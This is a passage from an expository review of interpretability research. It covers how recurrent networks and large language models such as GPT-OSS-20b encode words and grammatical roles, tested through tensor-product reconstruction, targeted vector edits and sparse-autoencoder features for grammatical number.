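ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles. Soulos and colleagues examined which words received them and wrote 47 rules that predict each word's role. The rules predict every role correctly for 98.7% of the commands. One rule is that *and* always has role 30, and no other word does. Another is that role 17 appears in every command with *after* and in no others, usually on *after* itself. The decoder could therefore use these two roles to determine whether a command has one part or two, and whether to reverse them.

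Most of the remaining roles encode a position within one part of a command. In *jump left after walk twice*, the last word before *after* has role 8 and the last word of the command has role 46. The researchers point out that every part has a last word, whereas most kinds of word are optional in SCAN. This may make positional roles more useful than roles for categories such as "direction word". If the last word of a part is *twice* or *thrice*, it specifies how many times the decoder should produce the action. Any other last word means there is nothing to repeat.

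The roles match grammatical categories less closely than these examples suggest. The rules assign role 36 to the number word *twice* in *jump and run twice* but to the action *jump* in *jump left after walk twice*, so one can interpret the role only by checking whether role 30 or role 17 is also present. A single label for role 36, like those Palangi and colleagues gave the roles of TPRN, would be wrong for many commands.

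Soulos and colleagues say that each rule is easy to understand but that the system as a whole is not transparent. They compare the 47 rules with the 151,688 needed in the worst case, where every word in every command has its own rule. That comparison favours the 47 rules, since any regularity at all would reduce the worst-case number. The rules work equally well for training and test commands, but the workshop version notes that any large sample of such an artificial language resembles the whole. A stronger point in the rules' favour is that they cover nearly every word in the language, whereas Palangi and colleagues could interpret six of TPRN's 20 roles.

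### Surgery on "jump and run twice"

To find out whether the network uses these pairs of words and roles, Soulos and colleagues edited them one at a time, a type of intervention they call constituent surgery. By their rules, the roles in *jump and run twice* are 28 for *jump*, 30 for *and*, 11 for *run* and 36 for *twice*. The network's vector E for this command should then be approximately

E ≈ W(*jump* ⊗ r₂₈ + *and* ⊗ r₃₀ + *run* ⊗ r₁₁ + *twice* ⊗ r₃₆) + b

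To change *twice* to *thrice*, one starts with the network's actual vector, subtracts one pair and adds another:

E′ = E − W(*twice* ⊗ r₃₆) + W(*thrice* ⊗ r₃₆)

The edit can change all 100 numbers in the vector, each by an amount that the fitted model specifies. The decoder then receives E′ in place of E. If it relies on the pairs, each edit should have a specific effect:

| Pair removed | Pair added | Expected output |
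|---|---|---|
| None | None | JUMP RUN RUN |
| *twice*, role 36 | *thrice*, role 36 | JUMP RUN RUN RUN |
| *run*, role 11 | *walk*, role 11 | JUMP WALK WALK |
| *jump*, role 28 | *look*, role 28 | LOOK RUN RUN |

In other commands, replacing a word also changes the roles of its neighbours, so the researchers updated those pairs too. They never replaced *and* or *after*, because that would change the roles throughout the command.

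The researchers made random series of such replacements in the same vector and checked the output after each one. Accuracy was 98.5% with no replacements and, according to the workshop version, stayed above 83% however many they made. This is a demanding test because each edit starts from the result of the previous one, so errors could build up.

Rebuilding the whole vector shows that most outputs need nothing outside the listed pairs, and surgery shows that individual pairs have the effects expected from their labels. The 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues found the same for GRUs that copy, reverse or interleave letters, with almost no errors. A probe could not have shown this. A probe trained to detect *thrice* would probably succeed, but it would not reveal how to change that word without disturbing the rest of the command.

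### Several descriptions can fit one network

High approximation accuracy shows that a role scheme is sufficient to rebuild a network's vectors, but not that the network uses every distinction in the scheme. If a network used only left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles could rebuild its vectors just as well by giving every "third" role the same vector, whatever its distance from the end. McCoy and colleagues say that ruling this out would require simplifying a successful scheme until any further simplification reduced its accuracy, which they did not attempt. The partly mismatched tree roles that ROLE found are an example of this problem.

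Fillers can also be bound to roles without the tensor product. In the 2018 experiments, McCoy and colleagues also tried multiplying filler and role vectors entry by entry. With vectors of 60 numbers, this rebuilt the reversing network as accurately as the tensor product did, with far fewer weights. The results therefore support only the more general idea that the network combines each filler with a role and adds up the combinations.

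ROLE may also not separate fillers from roles at all. Its filler vectors have 100 numbers and its role vectors 50, so the vectors for all 13 words can be linearly independent, as can those for all 50 roles. The linear map could then give each pair of a word and a role its own vector, so that *twice* in role 36 had nothing in common with *twice* in role 8. Such a model might reach the same accuracy and pass the same surgery tests, but it would describe a network that had memorised every combination, like the second speaker in Evans's example.

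McCoy and colleagues tested this possibility for the letter networks by withholding some pairs when they fitted the model. For instance, they fitted the model without examples of C in third place, although the network had been trained on them. If the network stored each pair separately, the model would have no way to predict the vector for C in third place. At best, it could assign the leftover letters to the leftover places at random, which would be right one time in six for three letters. For the GRUs, average accuracy was well above this level when a sequence contained several withheld pairs. The vectors for familiar letters and familiar places therefore combine in a regular way. Soulos and colleagues report no such test for SCAN.

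The clearest successes all come from artificial languages, which follow their rules without exception. When Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to the four sentence encoders, it had the lowest error for all but Skip-thought. It improved on a bag of words by 7% for InferSent, 21% for SPINN and 40% for the sentiment network. They had no decoder to test whether these improvements mattered, and they concluded that the results provide no evidence of compositional structure. McCoy and colleagues extended the method to large language models only in 2026.

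Even in the artificial languages, a network with compositional vectors may fail on new combinations of familiar words. The SCAN network's test commands resembled its training commands, and Lake and Baroni had found that similar networks often fail when they don't. Soulos and colleagues suspect that the complicated role scheme partly causes these failures, and propose using ROLE to check whether networks that generalise better have simpler schemes.

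Another explanation McCoy and colleagues offer is that training may produce regular representations only for the combinations in the training data. They compare this with word vectors, where *king* − *man* + *woman* comes close to *queen*. If *queen* had never appeared in the training text, its vector would be arbitrary and the equation would fail, however regular the other vectors were. Similarly, a network trained on sentences with *hedgehog* only as a subject might represent all its familiar sentences as combinations of words and roles, but still make mistakes when *hedgehog* is the object.

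## Large language models rebuilt from roles and fillers

A GRU that copies digits encodes its whole input in one vector, so that is the vector to rebuild. A large language model instead computes a vector at every layer for every token, which is usually a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Dogs jump.* has three tokens, so a model with 25 layers produces 75 vectors for it. In their 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues first rebuilt one vector per sentence in seven language models. They then rebuilt all the vectors for the input in one of these models and checked whether it could still do its tasks.

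Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token in a text. Their training text almost certainly includes some grammar lessons, but nobody labels the subjects and objects in the rest of it.

### One vector for a whole sentence

McCoy and colleagues used the vector of the final full stop as each model's representation of the sentence. The seven models process text from left to right, so a token's vector can contain information about earlier tokens but not later ones. The full stop is therefore the first token whose vector could contain information about the whole sentence. Earlier studies had also found that the vectors of punctuation marks contain such information, including whether a statement is true.

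The seven models are GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, OLMo-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen3-14b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. All are open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect their vectors. The researchers chose models that fit on a single graphics processor and recorded vectors at five layers of each, from the first to the last, using three kinds of text.

| Text | Example | What varies |
|---|---|---|
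| Lists | *Here is a list of words: lion, trouble, kindness.* | Three to five nouns out of 300 |
| Simple sentences | *The spy helped the poet.* | 80 nouns for occupations, 16 verbs |
| Varied sentences | *The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer.* | Also adjectives, relative clauses, passives and second clauses |

Language models have no component that reconstructs a sentence from the vector of its full stop, so the researchers trained decoders to do this. Each decoder is a six-layer transformer that receives only that vector. The decoders reproduced every simple sentence correctly, and typically more than 85% of the lists and more than 50% of the varied sentences, with a single wrong word counted as a failure. This accuracy requires the vector to encode more than which words the sentence contains.

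The researchers then rescaled the full-stop vectors so that every entry varied by the same amount. In language models, a few entries can have very large values but little influence on the output, and without rescaling, the rebuilding model might have learned mainly to reproduce those entries. They rebuilt the rescaled vectors from words and roles, as in the earlier work on recurrent networks, and gave the results to the same decoders.

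For simple sentences, the roles subject, verb and object were enough for perfect approximation accuracy at every layer. However, these sentences all follow the same pattern, with the subject always the second word and the object always the fifth. McCoy and colleagues point out that roles based on position would therefore contain the same information. The result shows that each vector is close to a sum with one contribution per word, but it doesn't show whether the roles are grammatical.

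In the lists, bidirectional roles, which give a word's position counted from both ends, worked about as well as the original vectors. Using the preceding word as the role worked much worse, even though that scheme has 301 roles and the bidirectional scheme has only 12.

### Position against syntax

The varied sentences can separate a word's position from its grammatical role. For these sentences, McCoy and colleagues defined a word's syntactic role as the chain of grammatical relations connecting it to the main verb. In the example about the runner, *runner* is the subject of the main verb, *polite* is an adjective modifying that subject, and *sailor* is the subject of the verb in the time clause. The table shows how the two schemes differ for one word.

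| Sentence | Syntactic role of *spy* | Bidirectional role of *spy* |
|---|---|---|
| *The spy helped the poet* | Subject | 2nd from start, 4th from end |
| *The tall spy helped the poet* | Subject | 3rd from start, 4th from end |
| *The spy helped the tall poet* | Subject | 2nd from start, 5th from end |

If the vectors depended on syntax, *spy* would contribute the same thing to all three, whereas if they depended on position, it would contribute three different things, and nothing would mark what these had in common.

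Bidirectional positional roles closely approximated all seven models, and the decoders were even more accurate with the rebuilt vectors than with the originals. Syntactic roles did substantially worse.

Bidirectional roles may have worked best because the decoders had to write the words in order, which might favour a scheme based on order. To check this, McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to write a parse of the sentence, in two formats, and gave them the same rebuilt vectors. Bidirectional roles still worked best. They conclude that the full-stop vectors mainly contain the sequence of words, and that the decoders may have learned to do the parsing themselves. A probe for syntax could also succeed on such vectors by learning to parse, even if the vectors had no syntactic layout.

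Jawahar and colleagues had found that tree roles fitted BERT's sentence vector better than positions did. But BERT reads in both directions, unlike these seven models, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

A more basic limitation of the full-stop experiment is that its decoders are not part of the language models. They show that the vector encodes the information and how it does so, but a language model might make little use of that vector when it continues a text. McCoy and colleagues designed their second experiment to remove this problem.

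### Replacing the whole input of GPT-OSS

In the second experiment, GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to answer questions using only rebuilt vectors of its input. The analysis took more than 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, so the researchers did it only for this model. They chose six tasks, shown here with shortened examples.

| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
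| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 * 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | *No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters.* | *No gamblers are polite agents.* |
| Running code | A function that puts Q in front of a list, applied to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | *The spy helped the poet.* | *The poet was helped by the spy.* |
| Present tense | *The economists stopped the tourists.* | *The economists stop the tourists.* |
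| Yes/no question | *The professor would visit the musician.* | *Would the professor visit the musician?* |

To change a sentence from the past to the present tense, the model has to identify the subject of each verb, because *stopped* is the same for singular and plural subjects but the present tense is *stops* or *stop*. The sentences often contain relative clauses and prepositional phrases, so the subject is not always the nearest noun. GPT-OSS was right on 76% of the syllogisms, 94% of the passives and more than 96% of the inputs in each of the other tasks.

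Each prompt starts with instructions and at least one solved example. These are the same for every input, so the researchers left the vectors for that part unchanged. From the first token that varies to the end of the input, they replaced every vector at each of GPT-OSS's 25 layers with one rebuilt by a formula. The model then wrote its answer in the normal way.

The researchers compared position-based roles with task-specific roles. They also tested whether a token's vector contains only that token or the earlier ones too. The four combinations for the vector of *helped* in *The spy helped the poet* are as follows.

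| | Only the token itself | The token and all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| **Position** | *helped* as third word | *The* as first of three, *spy* as second of three, *helped* as third of three |
| **Task-specific** | *helped* as verb | *The* as subject's determiner, *spy* as subject noun and *helped* as verb, all as seen from the verb |

In the bottom right scheme, each role combines the place of the earlier word with the place of the token whose vector contains it, so "as seen from the verb" is part of the role. Combined roles allow for a word affecting the vectors of different tokens differently. McCoy and colleagues give the example of *The tall poet helped the spy*, where *tall* describes *poet* but not *spy*, and so probably affects the two nouns' vectors differently.

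This scheme gave the highest accuracy in all six tasks. The largest accuracy gap between GPT-OSS with its own vectors and with the rebuilt ones was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector contains only its own token did less well, so the vectors evidently combine information about several words.

The rebuilt vectors also limit how much the model can have worked out before it starts to answer. Each is a sum of separate contributions from the tokens, so it can't contain a term that depends on two numbers at once, such as the product of −6 and 3. GPT-OSS still solved nearly as many problems with them as before, so it probably does the multiplication while writing the answer, or at least can.

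### Roles written by people

McCoy and colleagues wrote the task-specific roles themselves. For each task, they designed a procedure that assigns every token a role, based on what they knew about arithmetic, logic, code or English. In the code task, one role is "second element of the list y". In arithmetic, a number's role includes whether it is negative and which operators came before it.

The experiment therefore tests how GPT-OSS encodes structure, not which categories it developed in training. McCoy and colleagues chose this restriction to separate how a network represents features from the harder question of which features it has. In TPRN, by contrast, training determined what the slots were for, and the researchers had to find out afterwards.

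The number of roles in a successful scheme also can't be used to estimate how many categories the model has. The scheme for passives has 1,130 roles, but the model may have fewer categories because, as with the recurrent networks, a scheme can succeed even if it makes distinctions that the model ignores. The researchers relied on this possibility when they used the same roles at all 25 layers, although they think the layers probably differ in what they encode.

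The number of roles can't explain the results in general, although a scheme with more roles has more vectors to adjust and might do better for that reason alone. In five of the six tasks, the best scheme had more roles than its main rival, the positional scheme that includes earlier tokens. But for syllogisms the best scheme had fewer, with 1,772 roles against 1,956. In the code task, even the simpler task-specific scheme, in which a vector contains only its own token, slightly outperformed the positional scheme with 99 roles against 1,329. In the three language tasks, syntactic roles were only slightly better than positional ones and also slightly more numerous, so these figures alone don't show which of the two GPT-OSS uses.

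### Why syntax did better this time

GPT-OSS was also one of the seven models in the first experiment, where position fitted its sentence vectors much better than syntax did. In the second experiment syntax fitted better, but position was a close second in the language tasks. Both experiments found a great deal of information about word order, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The poor fit of syntax at the full stop still needs explaining.

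McCoy and colleagues suggest that the vectors of other tokens may be more syntactic than the full stop's. Recording which noun is the subject would be useful in a verb's vector, because the model needs this to choose between *stop* and *stops*. The full stop has no such relation to any particular word.

The tasks may also matter. In the first experiment, the model was given sentences with no instructions. In the second, the prompt asked for a passive, present-tense or question version of the sentence before presenting it, so the model could encode the sentence to suit the request. Small recurrent networks learn different roles for copying and reversing, and a language model might similarly adjust its encoding to the instructions without further training.

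The two experiments also used different networks to read the vectors. In the first, the researchers trained decoders on up to 200,000 sentences, so the decoders could have learned to parse from word order. In the second, GPT-OSS's weights stayed fixed, so it could use only what it had already learned.

These explanations are compatible, but a researcher could test them separately by changing one thing at a time. For example, they could rebuild the full-stop vector of the same sentence with and without an instruction to make the sentence passive. If syntactic roles fitted the vector better with the instruction than without it, the task would be at least part of the reason.

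### Moving *polite* from the object to the subject

The evidence so far concerns whole vectors. To test whether GPT-OSS uses the individual pairs of words and roles, McCoy and colleagues edited those pairs, as Soulos and colleagues had done for the command language. They could now change a word's role as well as the word itself.

Suppose that GPT-OSS has to put *The economists stopped the polite tourists* into the present tense. The aim is to make it answer as if *polite* described the economists. The vector E of the token *tourists* should contain *polite* in the role "adjective of the object, as seen from the object noun". Call the vector for this role r₁, and let r₂ be the vector for "adjective of the subject, as seen from the object noun". The edit is

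E′ = E − W(*polite* ⊗ r₁) + W(*polite* ⊗ r₂)

In the intended sentence, *economists* and *stopped* would come after *polite*, so by the same reasoning their vectors should gain a pair that includes *polite*. The edit therefore affects several tokens at all layers, but the prompt stays the same. If GPT-OSS relies on these pairs, its answer should change from *The economists stop the polite tourists* to *The polite economists stop the tourists*.

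The answers changed as intended for 98.0% of adjectives, 89.2% of prepositional phrases and 95.8% of relative clauses. Moving a phrase means editing many pairs, so somewhat lower accuracy is not surprising. Relative clauses test grammar especially well because moving one can also change the form of a verb. If *who helped the poet* moves from *the spy* to *the economists*, the answer must contain *who help the poet* instead of *who helps the poet*. The past tense *helped* is the same in the singular and plural, so the model has to take the number from the clause's new position.

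The researchers tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 90.3%. Some edits replaced a word or number. For instance, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 * −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits like this worked 97.8% of the time. In the code task, moving a letter from one list to another worked 95.0% of the time. Both results are above the average, so some other types of edit must have scored below it.

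The designers of GPT-OSS did not build these roles into it. Some transformers add a vector for each position to their input, and an edit could work by changing those vectors. GPT-OSS has no such vectors and tracks order by rotating the vectors that its attention heads compare. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model must have acquired during training the information they edited.

They also repeated the edits on only the tokens being edited, leaving traces of these tokens in other vectors. Accuracy hardly changed when the edit replaced a word, but dropped substantially when it moved a word to another role. Information about which word occurs thus seems to be mostly in that word's own vector, while information about structure is spread over several. This may be another reason why the full stop alone revealed so little syntax.

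### Equal distances, different structures

Since roles based on position had done nearly as well in the language tasks, the edits might work by shifting *polite* a certain number of places, without involving syntax at all. To test this, McCoy and colleagues looked for pairs of moves that are the same in terms of position but not in terms of structure. One pair is:

- *The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian* becomes *The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian*.
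- *The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian* becomes *The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian*.

In both examples, *popular* moves from the fifth position to the eighth. In the first, it moves from a phrase that modifies the subject into the object. In the second, it moves from the object into a phrase that modifies the object. The researchers computed the edit for each move and applied it to both sentences. If the vectors encoded only position, either edit should work for either sentence.

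The table gives accuracy in percent. Each cell lists the number for the sentence with the modified subject first, then the number for the sentence with the modified object.

| Task | Modifier | *Popular* moves | Matching edit | Other sentence's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Later | 100, 94 | 0, 0 |
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 100, 94 | 3, 0 |
| Passive | Relative clause | Later | 100, 99 | 0, 3 |
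| Passive | Relative clause | Earlier | 100, 100 | 53, 7 |
| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | Later | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 100, 100 | 3, 7 |
| Present tense | Relative clause | Later | 98, 100 | 4, 38 |
| Present tense | Relative clause | Earlier | 98, 100 | 39, 61 |

For prepositional phrases, the edits depend almost entirely on structure. The accuracy of the matching edits also supports this conclusion. The rebuilding model has one set of vectors for "adjective of the object", fitted to sentences of different lengths in which that adjective appears in many positions. If GPT-OSS encoded only word positions, an edit made from these vectors would average over those positions and should often fail.

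The results for relative clauses are less clear. McCoy and colleagues summarise the mismatched edits as having low accuracy, but the highest figure is 61%, and two others are close to 40% and just over 50%. The matching edit is always better, as they say, but an edit designed for a different structure should not work more than half the time if only structure matters. GPT-OSS may encode a mixture of structure and position, or it may use similar roles for some of the adjectives in and around relative clauses.

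This is much better evidence for a grammatical category than TPRN's role for subjects, because the form of the pronoun was enough to explain the TPRN result. In this case, the adjective is the same word in both sentences and changes position in the same way, and only its grammatical relations differ.

### Pairs the rebuilding model had never met

Even a successful edit does not prove that GPT-OSS separates words from roles. As with the command language, the network might have an unrelated vector for each pair of word and role, and the rebuilding model might have learned these vectors one by one.

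To rule this out, the researchers withheld some pairs when fitting the rebuilding model, as they did for the letter networks. For the full-stop vectors, they used sentences with two clauses and four nouns, such as *The spy helped the poet, and the baker helped the judge*. For each of the four places, they chose ten nouns that appeared in the fitting data only in the other places. The language models were already trained, so the withholding affected only the rebuilding model.

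If a model stored each pair as a separate unit, the decoder could at best guess which leftover word belongs in which leftover place. With n words left for n places, only one of the n! arrangements is correct, so the best expected accuracy is 1/n!. For one withheld pair this is 100%, because the remaining word must go in the remaining place, so only tests with at least two withheld pairs can be informative. The best expected accuracy is 50% for two withheld pairs, 17% for three and 4% for four.

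All seven language models were well above this baseline, except at the first layer, where some were at or below it. In GPT-OSS, the rebuilt input vectors also did much better than the baseline on every task except arithmetic.

To make the test work, McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that pushes whole dimensions of the word and role vectors to zero, which makes it harder for the rebuilding model to give every pair its own vector. They chose the strength of the penalty using a separate set of withheld pairs. On that set, for lists in which all five words were in withheld places, the penalty raised accuracy from 0% to between 86% and 90% for the three language models they tried. For syllogisms with two withheld pairs, accuracy rose from 79% to 94%. For passives, it was 100% with or without the penalty.

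A control with two artificial encoders makes it unlikely that the penalty creates the regularity in the results. One encoder was a TPR with random vectors for letters and places, and the other had an unrelated random vector for each letter-place pair. When the researchers withheld no pairs, the rebuilding model worked well for both encoders. When they withheld some pairs, it succeeded for the TPR and failed completely for the other encoder. The method thus does not find regular combinations where there are none. The control also confirms that high approximation accuracy alone is not evidence of binding.

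In arithmetic, accuracy on the tuning set for two withheld pairs rose only from 8% to 43%, below the 50% baseline. GPT-OSS may represent small numbers in particular places as separate units, but the arithmetic test is also harder than the sentence test, which could explain the result. The researchers excluded three of the nine nonzero digits from each place, compared with ten of about 80 nouns in the sentences, so the rebuilding model had few examples from which to learn how digits and places combine.

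The test has a different limitation for the language tasks. To make sure that a noun withheld from a role never appeared in it, the researchers used sentences that all followed one pattern, so each syntactic role again matched a fixed position. The test therefore shows that the models combine words with positions in a regular way, but not that these positions represent grammatical roles. The evidence that they do comes from the edits to *popular*.

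The result bears directly on Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that the argument was about systematic representations, although many researchers have responded to it by testing whether networks generalise to new combinations. McCoy and colleagues tested the representations. Their test does not show whether GPT-OSS could correctly use a word in a role that the word never had in training.

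The study describes the finished vectors but does not explain how the layers produce them, so the success of tensor product representations (TPRs) does not mean that a transformer computes tensor products. Transformers usually contain no such operation. Several other proposed ways of binding fillers to roles in vectors are special cases of a TPR followed by a linear map, so the rebuilding would work equally well if the model used any of them.

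### Ordinary text and first reactions

All the sentences in these experiments came from small grammars that the researchers wrote. The varied sentences in the first experiment draw on 80 nouns, all for occupations, and never put one relative clause inside another. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could solve each of their tasks perfectly, which isn't true of most uses of language. Idioms, ambiguous phrases and unclear references may require information that doesn't divide neatly into words and roles. Nobody has yet rebuilt a language model's vectors for ordinary text from roles and fillers. Doing so would probably require a method that finds the roles itself, as ROLE did for the command language, because no one can list in advance every role that ordinary text might need.

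By early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or critique of the study. In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy draws a comparison with a pointillist painting, whose dots form a pattern only when seen from a distance. The comparison fits the edits, which change every number in a vector by a small, specific amount, although no single number stands for *polite* or "object".

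McCoy and colleagues also raise the possibility that the brain uses TPRs, but say that only recordings of brain activity could show this. A separate, recent brain-imaging study gives reason for caution. According to Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, the study suggests that people and language models differ in how they organise the meanings of sentences that contain the same words in a different order, such as *the dog bit the man* and *the man bit the dog*. The two findings are compatible, because a model can reliably bind *dog* to the subject in one sentence and to the object in the other without organising the two sentences as a brain does.

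## Grammatical features found without labels

McCoy and colleagues wrote the roles for GPT-OSS themselves, so their experiment could not reveal a category they had not thought of. Other methods look for recurring patterns in the network's vectors, and researchers name the patterns afterwards. The main one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input. To analyse a language model, a researcher freezes the model, collects its vectors for millions of tokens and trains the autoencoder on them. A common version computes

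z = TopK(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is a vector from the model, and the autoencoder learns the matrices W and the vectors b. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ. Each entry of z is one feature's activation, and the corresponding column of W₂ is that feature's vector. ĥ is therefore a sum of a few feature vectors, each multiplied by its activation.

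The autoencoder has many more features than h has entries, because a language model probably represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. Without the limit on active features, the autoencoder could copy h into z entry by entry, and z would reveal nothing new about h.

Suppose three features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder takes the dot product of h with each. For h = (1.2, 1.6), the results are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With k = 1, only the third feature stays active, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduces h exactly. The first two features would also reproduce h, but only together. Some autoencoders have no fixed k and instead add a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. This penalty would also favour using the third feature alone, because 2.0 is less than 1.2 + 1.6.

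The autoencoder's output is a sum of vectors, like a tensor product representation (TPR), but the autoencoder doesn't divide a feature into a filler and a role. It could represent "plural subject" as a single feature with no separate part for "subject".

### Removing and adding features

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or by having a language model summarise them. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that such a name is based on a correlation and doesn't show what would change in the model if the feature were absent. To find out, they set the feature's activation to zero and leave everything else unchanged, which subtracts the feature's vector, multiplied by its activation, from h.

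They tried this on features of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B that, judging by the models' weights, should affect a group of closely related output tokens. In each of 16 tests, they paired these features with others of matched size. In 88% to 100% of the pairs, removing the chosen feature changed the score of its main token more than removing the other feature did.

A researcher can also add a feature. In activation patching, the researcher gives the feature the value it has in another sentence. In steering, the researcher chooses the value, which is often higher than any that occurs naturally, so patching is the more realistic test of what a feature does in ordinary text.

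### Number units in an LSTM

Some earlier studies looked for such effects in a network's individual units. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues studied an LSTM trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. After *the boy near the cars*, for example, the LSTM should give *greets* a higher probability than *greet*. The researchers switched off its 1,300 units one at a time.

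Two units stood out for how much accuracy fell without them. Removing unit 988 lowered accuracy on sentences such as *the boy near the cars greets* from 87% to 54%, close to chance, and removing unit 776 lowered it on sentences such as *the boys near the car greet* from 92% to 48%. Each unit mattered for only singular or only plural subjects, so the researchers call them the singular and plural units. Neither was needed for sentences such as *the boy greets*, because other units also encode the number of the most recent noun.

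A third unit, 1150, stays active from the subject until its verb, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Its strong connections to the gates of both number units make those units keep the subject's number even when other nouns come in between. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated their main findings in LSTMs trained from different random starting values, a check that most of the role studies lack.

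Single units are often harder to interpret than these examples. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures.

### From *men* to a plural verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to trace number through Pythia-70M, a small six-layer transformer. They paired each prompt with one that differs only in the number of the subject. For example, they paired *the men in the park*, which needs a plural verb although the nearest noun is singular, with *the man in the park*. To measure which number the model favours, they combined 367 pairs of verb forms, such as *is* and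 *are*, so that the result would not depend on one verb.

The information about number takes the following path:

1. The vector that the model's vocabulary table supplies for *men* already contains "plural noun" features. One of them is strongest for words that refer to people, such as *men*, *workers* and *teachers*.
2. The first layer adds more plural-noun features to the same token. At this stage they depend only on the word itself.
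3. Attention heads carry the information to *park*, the last token. One route is direct. The other goes through *in*, the token after the subject, and leads to a feature that tracks whether the subject of the main clause (the "matrix subject") is plural.
4. On *park*, features for "generate a plural verb" become active. They favour forms such as *are* and *have*, but their more important effect is to suppress a feature that otherwise favours *is* and *has*.

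*Park* is the same word in both prompts, so the features on it must come from context. TPRN's plural role was never tested in this way.

Solinsky and Pakhomov measured a feature's effect by giving it the value it has in the partner prompt and calculating how much of the difference between the two prompts this edit eliminated. Suppose the model's preference for singular verbs is +1 after *the man in the park* and −1 after *the men in the park*. If removing a plural feature from *men* raises the preference to 0.26, the effect is 1.26 out of 2, or 0.63, which is the actual figure for the feature with the largest effect in prompts of this type.

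They measured links between features in the same way. In prompts such as *the dogs that the woman sees*, editing one plural-noun feature on *dogs* made up 75% of the difference in the main plural-verb feature on the last token.

The path also explains one of the model's errors. After *the boys that the mother*, the next verb should be singular, but the plural *boys* makes plural verbs more likely. In sentences with a plural main subject, the model copies the matrix-subject feature onto every later token, even where the next verb must agree with a different noun. When the researchers removed the feature from the last token, the model's preference for singular verbs increased and much of the interference from *boys* disappeared.

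The study does not explain how attention finds the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected the vectors that attention heads compare to contain a feature that matches a verb's position with its subject. For one important head, they removed each of the autoencoder's 1,024 features in turn, and 11.0% of the removals weakened the link between noun and verb by more than half. Random vectors had this effect 11.6% of the time, so the autoencoder had found nothing useful there. The main subject is always the second word in these prompts, so the model might be tracking the first noun instead of the subject. A prompt such as *near the car the men* could distinguish the two possibilities.

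### Is singular the default?

Linguists call a contrast privative if one value has a mark and the other is the absence of that mark. Number in English nouns is mostly privative, since *dogs* has an ending and *dog* does not. Solinsky and Pakhomov propose that Pythia-70M represents number in the same way. Nearly all the noun features they found are high for plurals, and features that are high for singulars appeared only in the longest prompts. Removing a plural feature also changed the verb more than adding one did.

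They then looked for similar features in two larger models. The table shows the effects for each model's main plural feature. The first number in each cell is the effect of removing the feature from a plural noun, and the second is the effect of adding it to a singular noun.

| Model | *The men in the park* | *The dogs that the woman sees* | *The man that the dogs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63, 0.26 | 0.64, 0.21 | 0.74, 0.19 |
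| Gemma-2-2b | 0.47, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.26 | 1.10, 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.46, 0.69 | 0.88, 0.96 |

In the last column, the edited noun is *dogs*, the subject of the verb that should come next. The 1.10 means the edit makes singular verbs more likely than the singular prompt does.

The shortage of singular features replicated well in the larger models. The researchers tested every feature in their dictionaries for these models' vocabulary tables (16,384 for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama) and found only one relevant singular feature, in Llama. But the difference between removing and adding did not replicate in Llama, where adding the main plural feature had a larger effect than removing it. The researchers examined only the vocabulary tables in the larger models, so the replication covers the plural-noun features but not the path to the verb.

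In Pythia-70M, removing features might have a larger effect than adding them for another reason. Eight plural features passed the researchers' threshold for prompts such as *the dogs that the woman sees*. The effects of removing them one at a time add up to 3.6, far more than the whole difference between singular and plural, while the effects of adding them total only 0.79. The model may need several plural features at once, so that removing any of them breaks the combination and adding one doesn't complete it. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Gemma only one feature passed the threshold for *the men in the park*, and removing it still had almost twice the effect of adding it.

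The LSTM had one unit for singular and one for plural. In sentences such as *the boy near the cars greets*, it made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that it defaulted to the plural verb form, which is more frequent because it is also the infinitive. So not every language model learns a singular default, even if Solinsky and Pakhomov are right that the pattern in their models comes from the training text.

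They also found that Pythia-70M has features that activate on plural nouns but do not affect the verb when edited. A feature can therefore reliably mark plurals without playing any part in agreement. They do not report how many of these features there are.

A feature can also affect a behavior when researchers add it artificially, even if the model doesn't normally use it for that behavior. One feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers added it to the last token of prompts such as *the dogs that the woman sees*. In unedited prompts, however, its activity depended on the number of *woman*, not *dogs*, so the model was not using it for agreement with the main subject. Before naming a feature, researchers therefore need to check both what effect it has when added and when it is naturally active.

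### The same features in many languages

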